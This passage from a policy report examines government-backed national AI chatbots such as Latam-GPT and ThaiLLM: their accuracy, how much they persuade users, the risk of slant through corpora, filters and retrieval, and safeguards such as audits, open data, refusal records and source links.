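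These errors occurred in English, about a country with a huge amount of official text online. The services did worse in Spanish. Gardner reports that 32 percent of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15 percent of the citations led to a page in Spanish. If a language as widely spoken as Spanish has this problem, Khmer and Kazakh probably do too, and this is part of the case for national models.

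A government has an advantage in answering such questions because its offices set the deadlines and can supply current documents. But official backing does not ensure accuracy, as New York City's failed legal chatbot shows, although that case provides no error rate to compare with the 13.9 percent. A fair test would ask an official chatbot and commercial ones the same local questions, then check every answer against the law.

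The government's advantage becomes a conflict of interest when the subject is politics. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR asked chatbots about false claims from foreign influence campaigns, and they debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. One researcher told NPR that a teacher would be delighted if students did as well with an ordinary search engine. A national chatbot might do as well with another country's propaganda, but the government that owns it has much less reason to want it to debunk claims made at home.

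Errors about voting also tend to come to light, because a voter who arrives on the wrong day finds the polling station closed. A student may never find out that a chatbot left the survivors out of its answer.

### Labels, warnings and a confident tone

A ministry's name on a chatbot could lead people to check its answers less if they see the ministry as an authority, or more if they distrust it. Several related experiments measured how far people were persuaded rather than whether they checked the answers.

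People seem to be less guarded when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in disputing it. They might well think the same of a government's chatbot. However, the best time to exercise is a trivial question, and people may argue harder about a serious subject such as a massacre.

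Warnings have had mixed results. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model talked people out of conspiracy beliefs. Warning them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. Forbidding the model to use facts did weaken the effect, which again suggests that the model persuades people mostly through the information it gives them.

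A warning about bias worked better. In an American experiment in December 2025 and January 2026, 2,144 people had a short conversation with ChatGPT about economic policy. Some first read a message about possible bias in language models, and the strongest version reduced persuasion by 28 percent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a brief lesson gave some protection. This may be because people do not mind an AI model arguing for something if they think its facts are sound, but trust the facts less when they suspect bias. If so, a ministry's name on a model would reduce trust among people who think the government slants the news and increase it among everyone else.

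Confident wording did not explain why AI models were more persuasive than people in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The models used fewer words that express certainty and fewer words that soften a claim than the human persuaders did, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the models' advantage. The study does not show whether the same chatbot would persuade people more, or lead them to check less, if it sounded more certain.

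None of these researchers put a government's name on the chatbot or measured how much people rely on a government-built one. A researcher could do both by giving students in Thailand a ThaiLLM assistant, showing the state's logo to a randomly chosen group of them, and recording how often all the students open a second source and what they know a few months later.

### One source compared with several

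Suppose that each source of information in our hypothetical country leaves out a given important fact with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A student who consults three sources misses the fact only if all three omit it:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

A student who relies on one source misses it with probability 0.3, about eleven times as often.

The number of sources also matters when each person consults only one. If ten friends each use a different source, the chance that none of them learns the fact is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million, so someone in the group almost certainly knows about the survivors and can tell the rest. If all ten use the same national chatbot, there is a 0.3 probability that it omits the fact, in which case they all miss it and nobody in the group can point out the omission.

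This assumes that the chatbot gives everyone the same account. Language models vary their answers, so if three answers in ten left out the testimony at random, only some of the friends would see it. Omissions caused by a filter, a document collection or a gap in the training text are more consistent, and a state has the most control over these sources.

The calculation for three sources depends on their being independent, and chatbots often are not. Developers train on much of the same web text, so a fact that is missing from the web is likely to be missing from all their models. Suppose that the fact has a 0.2 chance of being absent from this shared text, in which case every chatbot omits it. When it is present, each chatbot still omits it with probability 0.125, for reasons of its own. A single chatbot then omits the fact as often as before:

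0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3

But the chance that three chatbots all omit it is now:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.202

Checking three chatbots has cut the risk from 30 percent to 20 percent, whereas checking three independent sources would have cut it to below 3 percent. Checking more chatbots cannot bring the risk below 20 percent.

The probabilities are invented, but real chatbots do overlap. The four ThaiLLM assistants, for example, share one base model. Chatbots that retrieve from the same index can overlap even more. A Thai student who compares all four assistants would probably learn something about how each team tuned its model, but much less about facts missing from their shared training text.

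A source that does not depend on that text helps far more. If the student also asks a grandparent who worked at the docks, and the grandparent has the same 30 percent chance of leaving out the fact, the student's chance of missing it falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent.

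## Latam-GPT and the proposals for shared control and outside checks

A single state controls most government-backed models, so that government can shape the corpus, the tuning and the filter. Latam-GPT is an attempt to spread that control. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the project, and about 60 institutions in 15 countries take part, according to TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026). Other proposals would leave one government in charge but let outsiders check what it does.

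### Who builds and pays for Latam-GPT

Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, launched Latam-GPT on 10 February 2026. "We're at the table -- we're not on the menu," he said, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026). CENIA published the model's weights on 1 June.

Counts of Latam-GPT's participants vary. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) reports nearly 200 specialists in eight countries. Rivero's *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* (2026) reports 33 institutional alliances and more than 200 collaborators in 15 countries. According to the model's description on Hugging Face, more than 75 institutions gathered data. Some counts may include only partners with signed agreements, while others may include everyone who supplied text.

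Latam-GPT's budget is small. Rivero reports $300,000 from CENIA and $250,000 from CAF, a regional development bank. *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?* (Levy Daniel, 2026) also lists the Inter-American Development Bank and Chile's science ministry as funders, so the total may be higher. The University of Tarapacá in northern Chile separately invested $10 million in a supercomputing centre. In October 2026 Microsoft agreed to provide $250,000 in credits for its Azure cloud service, where the model already runs. These credits from an American company are worth almost half of the budget that Rivero reports.

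The credits last until February 2027, and Levy Daniel complains that CENIA has not explained how it will pay for the project or keep its contributors after that. Boric left office in March 2026. CNN Chile's *Casi $2.000 millones menos para Becas Chile* (2026) reports that the government's draft budget for 2027 would cut the science ministry's funds by about 7 percent, though it is unclear whether the cut would affect Latam-GPT. Rivero recalls a fibre-optic network that South American governments announced in 2009 and never built.

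### What went into the model

CENIA started from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It continued the pretraining on about 297 billion tokens, then tuned the model on instructions. According to Rivero, the project gathered 2.6 million documents from 20 Latin American countries and Spain. Their subjects include history, politics, food and Indigenous peoples. At the June release, CENIA was still promising to publish the corpus, a catalogue of its sources and a technical report.

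There is some evidence of the gap the project is meant to fill. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested models in Spanish on questions about Latin America and Spain. A small Llama model scored 69 percent on Latin America and 76 percent on Spain, and a small Mistral model scored 79 and 84 percent. The questions about Spain may have been easier, however.

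The project does less for Indigenous languages. Its corpus includes some text in them, but the model officially supports only Spanish, Portuguese and English, and its developers warn of limited performance in other languages. The model may offer Quechua and Guaraní speakers more information about their own people, but it was not designed to answer in their languages. Ulises Mejías, a critic of what he calls data colonialism, said in The World's *An AI that speaks the languages of Latin America* (2025) that even regional projects risk erasing communities that media and universities underrepresent.

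Levy Daniel also objects that the launch celebrated sovereignty while barely mentioning Meta's part in the model. Latam-GPT was not a chatbot, so the team built a public one, Copuchat, to collect training data. Copuchat runs on OpenAI's technology. If CENIA trains Latam-GPT on Copuchat's answers, the model could pick up an American company's slant.

### What the regional training achieved

CENIA released the weights without any test results, so Vladimir Araujo tested the model himself in Spanish in June 2026 and reported the results in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*. CENIA had published the two tests he used for regional culture, CHOCLO and Trueque.

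| Test | Latam-GPT (70B) | Meta Llama 3.1 (70B) | Google Gemma 4 (31B) | Alibaba Qwen3.6 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, regional culture | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque, regional culture | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX, general reasoning | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Latam-GPT beat Gemma by 8.2 points on CHOCLO, a lead Araujo credits to the regional corpus. But Meta's Llama, which was not trained on that corpus, beat Gemma by 6.3 points, so the regional training explains at most the remaining 1.9. The other 6.3 points may come from size, since a larger model can store more obscure facts. On Trueque, Latam-GPT answered 13 more questions correctly than Llama out of 500, a difference that could easily be chance.

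The loss in general ability is much larger. Araujo suspects catastrophic forgetting during the continued pretraining. However, he compared Latam-GPT with Meta's finished assistant, so the cause could also be that Meta's instruction tuning was better. Distinguishing between these causes would require the version of Latam-GPT from before instruction tuning, which CENIA has not released. A user also reported that the model sometimes gets stuck repeating one word, which would lower scores on tests that require an exact answer.

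Few people seem to use the model directly. LatamGPT's Hugging Face page showed 891 downloads in late July, a count that normally covers one month. In October, TeleSemana reported that the project still had no finished application for companies or the public. Nobody could yet rely on Latam-GPT as a main source of information the way they might rely on ChatGPT.

### Whether shared control limits slant

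In principle, a shared corpus makes it harder for one government to be the only source of text about itself. If the country in our harbour example contributed the official inquiry into the dock strike, a university in a neighbouring country might contribute the memoirs of exiled strikers. A ministry that wanted the memoirs removed would have to persuade CENIA, which does not answer to it.

Institutions in each country probably supply most of the text about that country. The corpus covers Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, whose governments control much of the press, so the slant of the text about them may depend heavily on whether it came from state archives, exiles or foreign universities. Only the catalogue, which is unpublished, could confirm the sources. No public rule appears to let a partner veto a source or a tuning example. Partners who disagree about a subject might instead agree to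 leave it out, and no user would then get much information about it from the model.

Shared control also ends when someone downloads the model. The developers leave filters and usage policies to whoever builds a service on it. A government could download the weights, add its own document collection and block questions about the strike without the other countries having any say.

So far, shared control limits slant only in theory, although there is no sign that any government has slanted Latam-GPT. A useful test would be to ask Latam-GPT and Llama the same questions about events such as Chile's 1973 coup and Venezuela's 2024 election. Differences between their answers would show what CENIA's training had changed, but not which partner's text caused the changes.

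### Buying, building or adapting

A government has to decide whether it needs its own model before it decides how to share control of one. In February 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed seven criteria for the first decision. They give no weights or formula because the right answer depends on the country. The last column of the table below applies the criteria to a small country with a low-resource language, few AI engineers and little computing power.

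| Criterion | What the government should ask | Small country with little computing |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Who sets the model's norms, and who could withdraw it? | Favours a model the country holds itself |
| Privacy and security | Where do citizens' questions go? | Favours local machines, which could run an unaltered open model |
| Cost | What will it cost to start and to run? | Favours buying while use is low |
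| Economic development | Will local people and firms gain skills? | Favours adapting an open model |
| Resources | Are there enough experts, processors and electricity? | Rules out training from scratch |
| National fit | Do existing models handle the language, law and customs? | Depends on tests of current models |
| Changing costs | Could the best choice be different in two years? | Favours small pilots and regular reviews |

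A government that buys a model can pay a foreign company per token or license a private copy. Paying per token is quick but costs more in a language like Khmer. Lu and colleagues also describe mixed arrangements, such as a purchased model that answers from documents the government holds. They suggest this arrangement for legal advice when a government lacks the skill to build a reliable system.

Adapting an open model counts as building in their scheme, but it is better to treat it as a third course because the cost is so different. Florez (2026), in slides about Latam-GPT, uses a standard estimate of the computing that training takes:

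computing = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The computing needed to train a model of a given size grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens and CENIA added 297 billion, so the additional pretraining took about 2 percent as much computing as the original.

Figures that Lu and colleagues collected also allow a rough estimate in dollars. One open model, Olmo 3.1, took 1.376 million processor hours at a cost of about $2.75 million, or $2 an hour. At that price:

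adapting Llama into the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION: 76,000 hours × $2 = $152,000

training Apertus from scratch: 6,000,000 hours × $2 = $12 million

Failed and experimental runs raise the total to between 1.2 and 4 times the cost of the final run, or about $180,000 to $610,000 for the adaptation and $14 million to $48 million for the model trained from scratch. Both ranges exclude salaries and the cost of collecting text, and some of the processors cost more than $2 an hour.

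For the small country, the criteria point towards buying foreign services for ordinary office work and adapting a small open model where the language or privacy requires it. The model need not be large. SEA-LION's team cut its main model from 70 billion to 27 billion parameters after users in the region said they preferred something cheaper to run. Lu and colleagues also recommend modest early spending on pilots and national tests. They argue that a country that waits builds up "capability debt", because skills come from practice and falling computer prices do not replace them. As builders themselves, they may overrate the benefit of early practice, but text and tests would be useful even to a government that only buys services.

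### The objection that global models improve faster

On one view, governments are spending public money on models that will be out of date before anyone uses them. In *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo argues that a team adapting an existing model also inherits its limits. Latam-GPT was built on a 2024 model, and two years later Gemma and Qwen models less than half its size beat it by more than 30 points on general reasoning. Rivero adds that large companies could adapt their own products to the region at little extra cost. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* doubts that the region's institutions can keep investing while its best researchers leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

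Araujo replies that the weights will soon be obsolete, but the corpus and the tests can improve any later model, including foreign ones. Developers can also use the corpus for retrieval, without training anything. Rivero stresses that the project taught people to build a model when they would otherwise only have used other people's. Latam-GPT's reported budget is also modest, at less than New York City spent on its failed legal chatbot.

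The objection is strong for Latam-GPT as a product, because global models already handle Spanish and Portuguese well and the measured gain in regional knowledge is small. It is weaker for Khmer or Lao, where the cheaper foreign models still fail, though the best ones have improved quickly in those languages. The reply depends on data that others can use, but CENIA had not published its corpus when it released the model.

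Levy Daniel suggests the partners could stop building models and press the leading companies to train on the regional corpus. That would be cheaper and reach more people, but the companies would decide how much weight to give the corpus. Any official slant in it would also spread to models that people use worldwide, so outsiders should be able to examine the corpus before companies train on it.

### Human rights assessments before launch

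In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that calls for governments to assess how AI systems affect human rights. For a national chatbot, an assessor would check which documents it retrieves, what its filter blocks and who can see users' questions. The assessment could cover every point where slant can enter the system, but it is most useful for retrieval and filters, because a ministry can still change those easily before launch.

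Canada already requires federal departments to assess automated systems that help make administrative decisions and to publish the results. The European Union's AI Act provides for a similar assessment when public bodies use certain high-risk systems. Neither rule would usually cover a chatbot that only answers questions about history.

A government might refuse an assessment because it would delay the launch, or because the government would have to put in writing that its filter blocks lawful criticism. A ministry that assesses its own chatbot can leave out awkward questions, so the assessor needs to be independent.

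### Open weights and published data

Araujo calls for openly licensed regional data, and the Swiss team behind Apertus made its whole model open so that others could reuse the parts. With published data, anyone can check the corpus and the tuning examples for slant, for instance by counting how many documents about the dock strike came from the state. With open weights, they can test the combined effect of all the training. Slant added by retrieval or filters would not show up in either the data or the weights.

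Singapore, Thailand and CENIA have all released model weights, but the weights can still be hard to use. At two bytes per parameter, Latam-GPT's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes of memory, which requires several expensive processors. A small human rights group would probably have to rent them.

Lu and colleagues give two reasons for a state to keep its model closed: publishing the training data gives away the country's advantage, and others can retrain open weights for harmful purposes. Copyright is another obstacle to publishing the data, since a newspaper that lets CENIA train on its archive has not necessarily agreed to let everyone download it. Publishing only a list of the sources and each one's share of the tokens would avoid most of these problems and still show whether official text dominates.

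### Outside audits in the local language

Lu and colleagues recommend external audits for higher-risk uses. An audit of the live service can detect slant wherever it enters, including at the filter, but usually cannot show where it came from. The best existing example is Pan and Xu's testing of Chinese models, which did not require the companies' permission.

Audits are harder in small languages. *La Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks models for Spanish and related languages, estimated that less than a quarter of its Spanish test data came from Latin America, and it had no tests in the region's Indigenous languages. *El desempeño de la inteligencia artificial en el uso de lenguas indígenas*, a later study by BID Lab (the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm) and Microsoft, examines how AI performs in those languages. Researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers,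 but a model that reads Khmer badly cannot grade Khmer reliably. Auditors therefore need native speakers, who cost more and may live under the government they are auditing.

A government may oppose outside audits because it fears embarrassment, or may argue that the auditors are foreign and apply foreign values. Its laws can also make an audit illegal even if they don't mention AI, as Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy may do. Auditors abroad could do some of this work if the service accepts connections from other countries.

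### A public record of refused subjects

An auditor can find a blocked subject only by thinking to ask about it. Suppose a filter blocks 20 of 2,000 political subjects and the auditor picks 100 at random. Each blocked subject has a 5 percent chance of being among them, so the chance of missing all 20 is about:

(1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 36 percent

A public record of the subjects a chatbot is blocked from discussing, the legal reason for each block, and who ordered it would fill this gap. No detailed proposal for such a record seems to exist for state chatbots. The nearest equivalent is the Santa Clara Principles, in which civil society groups ask internet companies to publish figures on what they remove and ask governments to disclose their own removal demands. Lumen, an American archive, has spent more than twenty years collecting requests to remove online material.

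Such a record would cover the filter applied when the model answers and the refusals that developers teach during tuning. It would not show when an answer discusses the strike but omits the survivors. The Jais developers came close to this openness when they published their chatbot's instructions. China's standard requires companies to compile questions that a model should refuse, but the list is meant for testing rather than publication.

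A government has a fair reason to keep some details secret, because an exact list of blocked words would help people get around a filter on bomb-making instructions. It could publish the blocked subjects without listing the words. A government that blocks criticism of itself has a stronger reason to refuse to publish even the subjects, since the list would show citizens what it does not want them to read.

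### Sources in the answers

A June 2026 presentation from CEPAL (2026), the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America, describes a planned tool, connected to the Open Knowledge Foundation, that would let AI systems answer from public data and link each answer to its source. The links would address slant that comes from the sources a system retrieves. If our student saw that every link under an answer led to the ministry of defence, they might look for the survivors' account elsewhere.

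ThaiLLM's public website already shows sources, but many readers will not open them. Readers also cannot tell from links which documents the operator left out, so the operator of such a service could state what its collection contains and also have it search independent archives.

Linking to sources is probably the easiest safeguard for a government to accept, because links to official pages make a chatbot look more authoritative. The government is more likely to object to links to an exile newspaper it has banned.

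### Keeping rival services legal

Lu and colleagues advise governments to use several suppliers, mainly to avoid depending on one. The same policy protects citizens by giving them another source to ask, though it does not remove slant at any entry point.

Singapore, Switzerland and Thailand allow foreign chatbots, while China and Iran have cut off many foreign services. Even where foreign chatbots are legal, newspapers, archives and living witnesses are better checks on the national model than a second chatbot, which may have the same gaps.

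Governments can give respectable reasons for blocking foreign services, which may send citizens' data abroad or spread an enemy's claims in wartime. Both problems have narrower remedies. A state can screen what people send abroad, as Thailand does, and a ministry can publish its own evidence against a false claim. Blocking every rival would also leave citizens with no quick way to notice when the national model is wrong.
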